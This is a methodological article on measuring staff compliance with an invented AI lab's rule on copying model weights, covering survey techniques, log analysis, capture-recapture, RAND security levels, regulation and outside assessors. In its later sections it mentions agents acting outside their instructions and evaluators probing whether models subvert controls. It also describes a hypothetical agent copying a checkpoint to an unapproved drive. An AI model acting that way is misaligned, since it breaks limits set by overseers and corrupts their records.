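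Random answers could produce a gap of that size if nearly a fifth of respondents ticked without thinking. In surveys that asked people whether they had done this, between 2 and 19 per cent said yes. Sagoe and colleagues also found that the advantage grew with the sensitivity of the question. More honest answers could explain this, but so could random ticking, because they measured sensitivity by how far the direct estimate was from 50 per cent, and random ticking has its largest effect when that distance is large. Only one study in the review, Höglinger and Jann's, checked each person's answers against the truth.

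Better instructions may reduce the problem. *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model* (Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch, 2020) reports an earlier experiment in which people received word puzzles, one of them virtually impossible, and had a reason to claim they had solved them all. Detailed instructions and practice questions reduced false positives among highly educated respondents, which is encouraging for a survey of AI researchers. But 19.2 per cent of the people who received them dropped out, compared with 3 per cent of those who received brief instructions. At a similar rate, the lab would lose almost 60 of its 300 respondents.

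Sayed, Cruyff and colleagues (2026), in *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering*, propose measuring random answers directly, because comparing the two groups in the extended model can't detect them. They add a crosswise question whose correct answer the researchers know. Anyone who gets it wrong counts as having answered at random, and about as many others will have guessed correctly. If 5 per cent of people at the lab got it wrong, about 10 per cent would therefore be answering at random, and the lab could correct an estimate of 14 per cent like this:

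corrected share = (0.14 − 0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.10) = 10 per cent

Sayed and colleagues applied a version of this correction to four surveys of elite athletes, and it substantially reduced some estimates of doping. They say researchers still need to test the corrected figures where the true share is known.

### Software piracy and computer misuse at work

Researchers have used randomized response to study how people misuse computers, though mostly not to count security workarounds. In *Applying the Randomized Response Technique to Elicit Truthful Responses to Sensitive Questions*, Kwan, So and Tam described two online studies of software piracy. According to HKUST (2011), the Hong Kong university where they worked, participants in the randomized groups secretly chose a number from one to four. A random number then flashed on the screen, and participants answered one of two statements depending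 on whether it matched theirs. One pair was "I have a lot of software that was copied without authorization" and "I like holidays".

People in these groups were more willing to report piracy than those who answered directly, and the difference was larger for behavior and intentions than for attitudes. Compared with randomized response, direct questions also seemed to exaggerate how much attitudes and the certainty of punishment influenced piracy, and to understate the influence of software cost. A lab that relied on direct answers could similarly overestimate how much the threat of punishment prevents workarounds and underestimate how much it would help to make approved storage easier to get.

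Chu, So and Chung (2018), in *Applying the Randomized Response Technique in Business Ethics Research*, used the method to study employees' misuse of information systems. Their online questionnaire used rating scales instead of yes-or-no questions, and they studied how the severity of punishment affected attitudes to misuse and, through them, behaviour. Respondents were generally more willing to disclose misuse when chance hid their answers. *Bayesian randomized response technique with multiple sensitive attributes* (2018) extends the statistics to several sensitive questions at once, so researchers can study how misuse relates to its possible causes without knowing anyone's true answers.

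These results are promising for workplace surveys, but they depend on the "more is better" assumption because the researchers had no record of what each person had done. Misuse is also a broader category than workarounds, because it includes private use of a work computer that serves no work task. *Measuring and analyzing compliance in cybersecurity*, a University of Twente project description, proposes using randomized response to measure whether staff follow security rules, but it reports no results.

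### When to hide answers and when to ask directly

The choice depends on how much honesty the method adds and how many people can answer. If the admission rate is 60 per cent, as before, a direct survey will on average give 6 per cent instead of 10. Statisticians combine this bias with chance error as follows:

typical error = √(bias² + standard error²)

With 300 respondents, the direct survey has a typical error of about 4.2 points. Forced response would have an error of 5.1 points if the admission rate stayed at 60 per cent, would match the direct survey if the rate rose to about 73 per cent, and would have an error of 3.3 points if everyone were honest. With 3,000 respondents, it would match the direct survey if the rate rose to just over 61 per cent, because chance error shrinks as a survey grows while bias stays the same. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor,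 2020) examines the same trade-off between bias and precision in 30 years of list experiments.

Forced response therefore makes most sense for a large organisation whose staff have strong reasons to fear an honest answer. Staff should roll real dice, because the employer could record an on-screen roll, and should practise on harmless questions first. The survey should explain that a yes required by the dice is not a confession.

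The crosswise model works better when respondents would avoid saying yes even if the dice required it. It suits educated staff who will read detailed instructions. The survey should include a question with a known answer to detect random ticking. The model works poorly when few people have probably broken the rule, because a small rate of false positives could then account for most of the estimate. A list experiment is easier to explain and needs no dice or birthdays, but it suits only surveys with thousands of respondents.

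The invented lab should ask directly and put its effort into anonymity and a high response rate. With only 400 people, it is too small to test which method its staff answer more honestly. If it gave half of its 300 respondents the direct question and the other half the dice version, and the dice made everyone honest, the expected results would be 6 per cent for the direct question and 10 per cent for the dice. The standard error of that 4-point difference would be about 5 points.

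## Comparing the sources and combining them

The invented lab's logs have produced 60 confirmed workaround sessions, and 18 people have admitted to a workaround in its survey. The lab can't tell at a glance whether these figures agree, because the first counts sessions and the second counts people. If they disagree, the lab needs to know roughly how well self-reports usually match records. Several studies have tested this for everyday computer use.

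### How far self-reports match recorded behaviour

In *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?*, Wash, Rader and Fennell (2017) collected survey answers and behaviour data from 122 people over six weeks. Self-reports correlated with recorded behaviour for relatively few security behaviours, mostly tasks that require a specific, regular action. Security is almost never people's main task at a computer, and the researchers concluded that several important behaviours don't stand out enough for people to report them accurately. By the same reasoning, an engineer who copies a checkpoint every Friday could probably describe the habit well in an October survey, but might have forgotten a single hurried copy made in July.

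Even a strong correlation doesn't show that the amounts are right. If everyone at the lab reported exactly half of their workarounds, the correlation would be perfect, but the reported total would be half the true number.

In one study of software updates, people's answers were wrong in amount but fairly consistent. Redmiles, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Asking for a Friend*, used records of when 517,932 Windows computers in the US each installed one of 11 updates to programs such as Flash and Firefox. They then showed 2,092 people an image of one of the original update messages and asked some how soon they would install the update, and others how soon they would advise a friend to install it.

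The median computer received the update within a few weeks. People answering for themselves gave a median answer of "within a week", and people advising a friend gave "immediately". Asking about a friend moved the answers further from the records here, though survey writers often do it to make honesty easier. People probably gave the advice they knew to be right. A lab that wants to know what happens on a team should therefore ask what colleagues do rather than what they should do.

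The survey was more reliable about general habits. People who said they usually updated quickly also said they would install this update quickly, and computers with a history of fast updates did install it faster. But the relationship was stronger in the survey, with an average odds ratio of 5.85 compared with 1.55 in the records (1 would mean no relationship). A researcher using only the survey would have correctly concluded that habits mattered but overestimated how much.

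The survey revealed little about how details of the messages affected updating. Computers installed Flash updates faster when the message mentioned only security, and installed an Adobe Reader update more slowly when the message said it required a restart. Neither difference appeared in the survey, and many respondents seem not to have noticed such details. The restart result comes from only two messages, released two years apart, so something else may explain it. Still, to find out whether a shorter storage request form would reduce workarounds, the lab would do better to try the form with some teams than to ask staff to predict their reactions.

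The gap between a week and a few weeks doesn't measure dishonesty, because the survey and the records covered different people. The updates also came out between 2009 and 2012, while the survey took place in 2018. Respondents were describing what they intended to do, and many people sincerely intend to install an update within a week.

Researchers have also tested questionnaires that score people's security habits. The best known, the Security Behavior Intentions Scale (SeBIS), has 16 questions in four parts. Egelman, Harbach and Peer (2016), in *Behavior Ever Follows Intention?*, found that each part correlated with a matching behaviour: recognising a phishing website, creating a password that was hard to crack, applying updates and using a phone's lock screen.

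A later test was less encouraging. Sawaya, Lu and colleagues (2024) developed a 20-question scale and compared it with SeBIS in *A High Coverage Cybersecurity Scale Predictive of User Behavior*. They used each scale, together with age and other personal characteristics, to predict which of 444 Mac users had an operating system version that still received security updates. Given one user who did and one who didn't, a model using SeBIS would correctly identify the one who did 51 per cent of the time, and a model using the new scale would do so 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

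The scales did somewhat better at predicting who cleared their browsing history (63 per cent for SeBIS and 69 per cent for the new scale). These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones, because a correlation can be real but too weak to predict what one person does. The lab shouldn't use such a questionnaire to decide which engineers to watch.

Records can be wrong too. Of the 501 Mac users in Sawaya and colleagues' original sample, 57 reported a system version that conflicted with the one their browser sent automatically. Some may have picked the wrong version from the list, but browser extensions can also change what the browser sends. The researchers removed all 57, which may have made self-reports look slightly more accurate by excluding careless respondents.

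People find it especially hard to report how much or how often they do something. In *How We Browse*, Lut, Wang and colleagues asked 31 people on a university campus how long they spent online each day, then recorded their browsing for 14 days in 2019. About 81 per cent had overestimated. The software recorded only the Chrome browser on computers, so some of the apparent overestimation may have been time spent on phones. About half of the website categories people named as their most visited were correct. Lut and colleagues conclude that self-reports suit relative questions, such as which sites someone visits most, better than questions about time. The lab's survey asks only whether someone copied a checkpoint to an unlisted location at least once, which is easier to answer than how many times.

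These studies mostly concern ordinary users and routine habits, and few participants had reason to fear answering honestly. Technical staff may remember their actions more accurately because they understand the systems better, but they risk more by admitting they broke a workplace rule. In the Dutch test with people caught for benefit fraud, only a quarter admitted it to an interviewer. None of this research provides a correction factor that an AI lab could apply to its own survey.

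### When the sources disagree

The lab should first convert its results to the same unit and period. Suppose the 60 confirmed sessions belong to 36 people. Of the 400 people surveyed, 300 responded, so about 27 of the 36 did if they were as likely to respond as their colleagues. Only 18 respondents reported a workaround, so at most about two-thirds of the 27 admitted one.

The lab can calculate this without finding out how any individual answered, but the result depends on who responded. If only 18 of the 36 people took part, all 18 could have answered truthfully. Some people may also have broken the rule without knowing it. If nine respondents chose "I don't know whether the location was on the list", confusion about the list could explain the whole gap.

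| Disagreement | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Logs high, survey low | People don't admit the workaround or don't recognise it; those who use workarounds most didn't respond; reviewers confirmed some false alarms | Count the "don't know" answers and have a second reviewer recheck a sample of confirmed sessions |
| Survey high, logs low | The detector misses some kinds of copy; some devices send no logs; respondents included approved exceptions or earlier months | Plant copies like those that staff describe, and ask a few volunteers how they understood the question |
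| Interviews reveal a practice that neither logs nor survey picked up | No detection rule or survey question covers it; it ended before the quarter; it is a rumour | Search older records for the location and add the practice to the next survey |
| Logs and survey both low, but storage is still slow | Staff use a route that neither source covers, or they wait and finish late | Observe a team near a deadline and check whether its work is late |
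| Log count falls, confidential reports rise | Staff trust the reporting channel more, or copy files where there are no logs | Repeat the planted events and compare waiting times for storage |

Asking volunteers how they understood a question takes little effort and works best before the survey starts. Redmiles and colleagues had six people think aloud as they answered a draft survey, and revised it after each interview until no new problems appeared.

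Sometimes the sources disagree but are both right, because they measure different things. *Seeing the Signs of Workarounds*, by Beerepoot, Lu and colleagues, describes a Dutch hospital where nurses had to measure patients' vital signs before the doctor's 9 a.m. visit and enter them in the computer immediately. One nurse took the measurements at 8:00 but entered them at 11:04. If a survey asked whether the patient had been measured on time, the nurse could truthfully say yes, while a log check based on the time of entry would count the measurement as late. The nurses were short of time before the visit, and there weren't enough portable computers. The hospital could buy more computers or spread the deadlines over the day.

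Under the same hospital's rules, nurses were supposed to screen patients for malnutrition after admission, but staff sometimes did it while patients were waiting to be admitted. If the hospital counted only screenings after admission, it would wrongly conclude that staff had skipped these patients. Screening early gave the ward nurses more time and had no obvious drawbacks.

The researchers knew what to look for because they had already identified 51 workarounds through interviews and observation at five other healthcare organisations. With a team from the hospital, they picked eight that seemed possible to find in its data, and found all eight. This is good evidence that interviews can guide a log search, but not that logs can reveal most workarounds, because the team chose the eight partly for being detectable.

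### Estimating what both sources missed

The lab can also use two incomplete sources to estimate how many workarounds appear in neither. Suppose staff confidentially describe 25 workaround sessions from the quarter to the gatekeeper, and 15 of these are among the 60 that reviewers confirmed from the logs. The lab then knows of 70 different sessions (60 + 25 − 15).

The logs caught 15 of the 25 reported sessions, or 60 per cent. If they caught the same share of all workarounds, the total is:

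total = number in logs × number in reports ÷ number in both = 60 × 25 ÷ 15 = 100

| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In logs | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Not in logs | 10 | 30 (estimated) | 40 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Biologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to count fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. At the lab, the confidential reports serve as the second catch and, unlike planted events, describe real workarounds.

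With only 25 reports, the estimate is imprecise. The 95 per cent interval for the detection rate runs from about 41 to 77 per cent, which gives a total of 78 to 147 sessions. This interval covers only chance error, and the method also depends on several assumptions.

The most important assumption is that a session in the logs is no more likely than any other session to appear in the reports. Conspicuous events often appear in both sources. Someone who copies a huge checkpoint in a busy week may set off the detector and remember the copy well enough to report it. If this raised the overlap from 15 to 20, the estimate would be 60 × 25 ÷ 20 = 75, although there were actually 100 workarounds.

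The lab can reduce this error by estimating conspicuous and inconspicuous events separately. Suppose the 100 workarounds consist of 40 copies of complete checkpoints and 60 copies of fragments:

| | In logs | In reports | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete checkpoints | 36 | 20 | 18 | 36 × 20 ÷ 18 = 40 |
| Fragments | 24 | 5 | 2 | 24 × 5 ÷ 2 = 60 |
| All sessions together | 60 | 25 | 20 | 60 × 25 ÷ 20 = 75 |

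The separate estimates add up to the correct total of 100. But the estimate for fragments depends on an overlap of two sessions. It would have been 120 with an overlap of one, and 40 with an overlap of three. The lab would need several quarters of reports to use this correction with much confidence.

Dependence can also make the estimated total too high. If staff don't report copies that they assume the security team has already seen, the overlap will be too small. With 10 sessions in both sources, for example, the estimate would be 150. Explanations that the gatekeeper gets by asking about flagged sessions shouldn't count as reports, because those sessions are already in the logs and would inflate the overlap.

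Matching has to be accurate too. If a report gives only a vague date, the gatekeeper may fail to match it to the right session. Missing three of the 15 matches would raise the estimate from 100 to 125. The gatekeeper should ask for the date and destination of each copy, check that the copy broke the rule, and compare it with the list of confirmed sessions. The measurement team needs only the three totals.

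Both sources may be unable to detect some workarounds. If people made another 20 copies on devices without logs and would never report them, the estimate would still be 100 when the true total was 120.

### Comparing groups without linking names

The lab can compare its logs with its anonymous survey by group, without connecting anyone's answers to their sessions. Beerepoot and colleagues similarly compared hospital wards without using data about individual employees. Nurses could place a one-time medication order without a doctor in an emergency, but some also did so when a doctor was merely unavailable. The records didn't show which orders were emergencies, so the researchers compared one-time orders with all medication orders on each ward. One ward used one-time orders much more than the others.

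A ward's high rate of one-time orders is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that any particular order was a workaround. The study classified one-time orders as workarounds when the ward's rate exceeded a threshold, but some of them may have been real emergencies. A ward with sicker patients could also have a high rate without staff breaking any rule.

The lab could divide its teams into two groups of 200 people each, by how long they wait for approved storage. Respondents would pick their group from two lists of teams. The analyst who holds the key to the log codes would count confirmed sessions in each group, and the outside organisation running the survey would count the answers in each. They would share only the group totals, subject to the usual minimum group size.

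Suppose 150 people in each group respond, and 13 say yes in the group that waits longer and 5 in the other. The difference is about 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7, so the survey alone is weak evidence that waiting matters. If 45 of the 60 confirmed sessions also come from the group that waits longer, the combined evidence looks stronger.

But the lab still has to check how many sessions each group opened. If that group opened 15,000 of the 20,000 sessions, its rate is 45 ÷ 15,000, or 0.3 per cent, and the other group's rate is 15 ÷ 5,000, also 0.3 per cent. The people who wait longer may simply use the weights more often, which would give them more chances to use a workaround and could explain the survey difference as well.

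If many people in one group admit workarounds but the detector finds almost none there, the logs may have gaps, and the lab should check whether that group's devices are sending records. Even when the survey and logs agree, they don't show that the people who admitted workarounds are the ones in the logs. The lab promised not to find that out, and it can fix the storage without knowing.

### Why a range is better than one score

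If a director asks for a single compliance score, averaging the sources can give a worse answer than using the logs alone. Suppose the lab's logs identify 9 per cent of people (36 of 400), 6 per cent of survey respondents say yes, and the true share is 10 per cent. The average is 7.5 per cent, which is further from the true share than the log figure because both sources miss people and the survey misses more. The score would also rise if staff answered more honestly, even if their behaviour stayed the same.

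It would be more useful to report a range and state what each figure assumes. For the number of sessions, the main uncertainty is how many workarounds the logs catch:

| Assumption | Workaround sessions | Share of 20,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sessions the lab knows about | 70 | 0.35% |
| Logs catch 80 per cent | 75 | 0.375% |
| Logs catch 60 per cent | 100 | 0.5% |
| Logs catch 40 per cent | 150 | 0.75% |

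The planted events and the confidential reports both suggest 60 per cent, so 100 is a reasonable central estimate. But both may overrepresent events that are easy to detect, so the lab should keep the 40 per cent case in its report unless it finds better evidence against it.

The sources can limit each other's errors when the lab estimates the share of people who used a workaround. If 60 per cent of the respondents who used one admitted it, the 18 yeses represent 30 of the 300 respondents. If the 100 people who didn't answer were between half and three times as likely as respondents to have used one, they add another 5 to 30 people, for a total of 35 to 60. The logs identify 36 people, so the lab can report a range of 36 to 60, or 9 to 15 per cent of everyone with access.

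Whether this range is narrow enough depends on the decision. If the lab would add approved storage at either 9 or 15 per cent, it can do so now. If it would redesign the whole access system only above 12 per cent, it needs a better estimate, and the first step is to persuade more of the 100 non-respondents to take part next time.

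## What AI labs disclose about weight access and compliance

The invented lab can compare its logs with its survey, but customers, journalists and regulators outside a real lab have to rely mostly on what the lab discloses. A lab can make three kinds of statement about the same rule. It can describe a control ("Access to weights requires two people's approval"), give the result of a test ("We copied 50 dummy checkpoints to unlisted drives and detected 30") or describe what staff did ("In the third quarter, about 0.5 per cent of sessions broke the rule").

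Readers can easily mistake a lab's statements about its controls for evidence that staff comply with them. A lab can require two approvals to copy weights and still miss many unapproved copies. Its approval system can also pass every test while a team shares one approved account all quarter.

### What the labs have said

OpenAI reported in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) that staff needed approval from more than one person to reach storage that held model weights, and that this permission expired after a set time. By default, its research network blocked internet connections except to listed destinations.

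When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls. One required two people to authorise access to weights. Another limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because a leading model's weights are so large, this limit gives the security team time to notice a transfer. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) instead sets security goals for models according to how dangerous their capabilities are, using a scale from the research organisation RAND.

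Labs revise these policies often, so the details may have changed. All three documents mainly describe controls or goals. OpenAI also reported that outside consultants and its own staff had tested its research environment by attacking it, but it didn't publish the results. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents and published an outline of its results. It found several new weaknesses, some of which have since been fixed, and none that severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report.

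Anthropic has also disclosed breaches of its own safety policy. In October 2024 it said it had fallen short in a few ways, such as finishing a set of model evaluations three days late. The revised policy allowed staff to report possible breaches anonymously. Anthropic was candid about the lapses it knew of, but it did not indicate how many had gone unnoticed, and none of those it listed concerned who opened or copied weights.

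None of these documents gives a compliance rate for weight access. The invented lab could publish one by reporting its central estimate of 100 workarounds in 20,000 sessions and the range of 75 to 150. These totals would be of little help to a thief because they don't include the names of drives or teams.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024) introduced the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, after interviewing 32 experts, eight of them senior security staff at leading AI companies. Each level is a list of measures that should stop a certain class of attacker, and includes everything in the levels below it. These are some of the measures that affect staff:

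| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Access and records | Insiders and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access control, an access log and restrictions on sharing accounts | Basic training and internal reviews |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive interactions and monitoring of copies | Drills to find and educate staff who don't comply, and external reviews |
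| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying harder, with approval by several people | An insider-threat programme and simulated insider attacks |
| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Isolated storage and hardware protection for monitoring logs | Occasional integrity tests of employees and trial attempts to extract weights |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Supervised access for everyone, and storage cut off from outside networks except for weights in production use | A proactive search for unknown vulnerabilities |

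In 2024, RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve with the technology then available.

The levels are about attackers, not people who use workarounds, but workarounds can defeat the measures in the table. RAND points out that even if a system is otherwise well protected, a thief can take the weights from a less secure copy. If the invented lab met every requirement of level 3 for its approved storage, one complete checkpoint on an engineer's laptop would still be about as easy to steal as anything else on that laptop.

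A lab's claim to meet level 2 doesn't imply that it can stop insiders. RAND left them out of the threats that level 2 is meant to stop, although it called them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Drills for staff who don't comply begin at level 2, so a lab at that level should have some data on how its people behave. An outsider could reasonably ask how many people the drills covered and how many failed.

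At level 3, RAND recommends enforcing security policies through code instead of relying on people to comply. If the invented lab's software blocked copying checkpoints anywhere except approved storage, it would prevent most of the workarounds in the example. But storage requests would take just as long and engineers would still have deadlines, so the lab would need to find out whether engineers were now missing those deadlines or had found another way to work.

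The experts strongly disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some insisted that a lab can't secure its weights unless it drastically reduces the number of people with access, for example to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. The invented lab gives 400 people access, which is far too many by the stricter standard.

Reducing the number of people with access to model weights could cause workarounds. If a lab cut access from 400 people to 30 and changed nothing else, the other 370 would still have experiments to run. Some would probably ask a colleague with access to run things for them, or borrow the colleague's login. RAND suggests that restricted interfaces can ease much of this conflict between limiting access and letting people work, since many people need to use a model but don't need to read or copy its weights. The lab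 would then have to count access through the interface separately from direct access to the files.

RAND calls its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and publishing them does not certify any lab. When a lab describes its security as in line with level 3, readers should therefore ask who checked, and whether the checker looked at the design of the controls or at how people used them.

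### Protecting ideas as well as weights

Labs also want to protect their research methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, extends the scale to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. It defines five insight levels that add to the levels for weights. A lab should first meet a suitable weight level and then take further measures to protect its insights, but the two levels can differ, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

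Insights are harder to contain because they exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even weak attackers could readily exploit human and organisational weaknesses. Staff can also reveal an insight by accident in a conference talk or casual conversation.

The main remedy is compartmentalisation, which limits each person to the information and systems they need. It becomes stricter from level 2 upwards. Level 3 adds formal data classification, divided networks and insider-threat programmes. At levels 4 and 5, a lab might need government-standard vetting, isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

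Each step makes measurement harder. The invented lab can list the sessions in which someone could have copied a checkpoint, but not every conversation in which someone could have mentioned a training technique. Logs would cover only shared documents and code, and survey questions could cover only specific acts, such as sending a restricted document to someone outside the project. Strict compartments also give people a new reason to bypass controls when they need help from someone on another project.

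Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. This is a reasonable guess because the measures are close to ordinary industry practice, but the researchers didn't audit the companies.

### Legal duties

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish, including the parts on protecting unreleased model weights. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Each framework must also describe the internal governance practices meant to ensure that the company follows it.

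SB 53 sets no minimum level of weight security, and it doesn't require an independent audit or a published compliance rate. A vague framework is therefore easier to comply with than a precise one. The invented lab's 100 workarounds might not breach a framework that promised only to "maintain appropriate access controls", but they probably would breach one that promised staff would copy weights only to approved storage.

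The state would probably not learn of those 100 sessions from incident reports either. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, which an engineer's copy on a team drive would almost never cause.

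The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must decide which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders.

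Several of the code's measures resemble the invented lab's copying rule. Signatories keep a register of every device and location where they store unreleased weights, and set up alerts for copying to unmanaged devices. They authorise only the people and software that need access, and audit those authorisations at least every six months. A company can use other measures if they achieve the same objectives.

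The audit of authorisations checks who is allowed access, not what people do with it. It would have missed the newcomer who worked on borrowed logins, because his colleagues all had valid permission. The register of locations is more useful for finding workarounds, because a lab can search its network for checkpoints and compare the results with the register to find copies that nobody has reported.

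The code also calls for testing, including simulated attacks (red-teaming). Signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of them. They also send the office reports on their models and how they secure them, while the public may see only a summary. European regulators may therefore know much more about a lab's weight security than its customers do.

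### What outside assessors can see

Since October 2026, outsiders have had more access to two of the labs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. It also named the non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes the terms of access for METR's six researchers. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance,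 such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

This remit is broad enough to include weight security, but it doesn't guarantee an audit of who opened or copied weights. METR's next report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, not just the categories it had described in October. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

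If METR audited the copying rule on those terms, readers might learn that METR considered compliance good but not how many sessions it had checked. They would at least know that evidence was missing, because METR had the right to say so.

In November, OpenAI made agreements with four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives their subjects as model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Weight security is not on that list, and the four projects mostly examine how models behave, not how staff do:

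- According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and has a preliminary agreement to test its monitoring, according to OpenAI's plans as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
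- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment evaluations, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme fell short of Altman's pledge. Transluce states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can request more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

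Some of the publication terms would cause problems if a lab used them for a study of workarounds. Apollo Research can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told an assessor that everyone on the team used an unlisted drive, and no log showed this, the assessor could publish it only with the company's confirmation. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which would at least warn readers of a gap. Employees may also be cautious about what they say, since OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers the month before.

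Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In a study of weight access, the same restriction would prevent publication of results about unreleased models, whose weights SB 53 and the EU code are specifically meant to protect. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a similar study could still inform the people who oversee the company.

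Transluce will also publish what access it requested, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. An assessor of weight access could do the same for the logs it requests. If a lab supplied records for 15,000 of its 20,000 sessions, readers would know that any compliance rate left out a quarter of the sessions.

A lab may have to count assessors among the people who can access its weights. OpenAI gives assessors access to some internal resources, which can include model checkpoints. If six assessors at the invented lab could open weights, the rule would cover 406 people instead of 400, and the lab should include their sessions in its logs and their answers in its survey.

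### AI agents that use staff accounts

The people with access to weights increasingly use AI agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot it ran early in 2026 to assess the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The main concern was misalignment, meaning that an agent might pursue aims its developers didn't intend. Сизов writes that a new case of agents acting outside their instructions came to light every week or two from late August to mid-October.

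Even a well-behaved agent can make it harder to tell who accessed what. Suppose an engineer at the invented lab asks an agent to finish an evaluation overnight using the engineer's account. Approved storage is full, so the agent copies part of a checkpoint to the team drive. The storage log records a copy by the engineer, who was asleep at the time. In the next survey, the engineer truthfully answers that they copied nothing to an unlisted location.

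This resembles the newcomer's borrowed logins, except that a colleague who borrows a login can later explain why. With an agent, the lab may be able to read a record of its steps, if it kept one. The copy still belongs in the count of sessions that broke the rule, but whether the engineer belongs in the count of people depends on the instructions they gave. An engineer who says "Put it wherever there's space" has decided to ignore the rule, or at least not to think about it, while one who says only "Run the evaluation" has not.

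Agents can also distort the rates. If they opened another 60,000 sessions in the quarter and broke no rules, the workaround rate would fall from 0.5 per cent (100 of 20,000) to 0.125 per cent (100 of 80,000), even though staff behaved the same way. If a badly configured agent then made unlisted copies in 200 sessions, that single fault would triple the number of sessions that broke the rule. If those sessions ran under the accounts of 50 people who had used no workarounds themselves, the apparent share of people using workarounds would rise from 10 to 22.5 per cent (90 of 400).

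The lab should therefore report sessions by people and by agents separately. This requires logs that distinguish the two, which is a good reason to give each agent its own account, linked to the person who started it. When one agent starts another, the new agent's account must also be linked to that person, or the log will attribute a copied checkpoint to an agent with no recorded link to anyone. Each agent should also have only the permissions its task requires, since an agent with all of an engineer's access can reach every checkpoint that the engineer can.

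If agents have separate accounts, a lab can tell which agent made a copy and for whom, but not whether that person asked for it. To know that, the lab also has to keep the instructions given to the agent. These may include everything an engineer typed to it during a working day, so the lab's terms with staff need to state who can read them and for how long.

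## A worked measurement plan for one weight-access rule

The invented lab can measure compliance with its copying rule from 1 July to 30 September if it starts work a month earlier and allows about six weeks afterwards for analysis. The plan covers the 400 people with access to weights. The lab counts sessions opened by AI agents separately.

Airlines already do something similar in Line Operations Safety Assessments, in which trained colleagues watch normal work and record errors without naming anyone. The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Assessments (LOSA)* attributes the method's success to ten characteristics, including voluntary participation, joint sponsorship by management and unions, meetings to verify the data, and feedback to staff.

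### The quarter step by step

| Dates | Step | Who does it | Who may see names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–14 June | Publish written promises on names, discipline and record-keeping | Chief executive and staff representatives | Nobody, as there are no data yet |
| 15–30 June | Check which storage and devices send logs | Measurement team and system administrators | The analyst who holds the key to the codes |
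| 1–31 July | Interview 20 people | Outside interviewers | The interviewers |
| 1 July–30 September | Plant 50 harmless copies | Volunteers and a test coordinator outside the review team | The coordinator, for volunteers only |
| 1 July–14 October | Take confidential reports of workarounds | Gatekeeper | The gatekeeper |
| 1–14 October | Survey all 400 people | Outside survey organisation | Nobody |
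| Weekly from July to 16 October | Review flagged sessions | Two reviewers, using codes | The analyst with the key, and the gatekeeper for unclear cases |
| 19–30 October | Compare the results | Measurement team | Nobody |
| 10 November | Report to the board, and to staff the same week | Head of the measurement team | Nobody |

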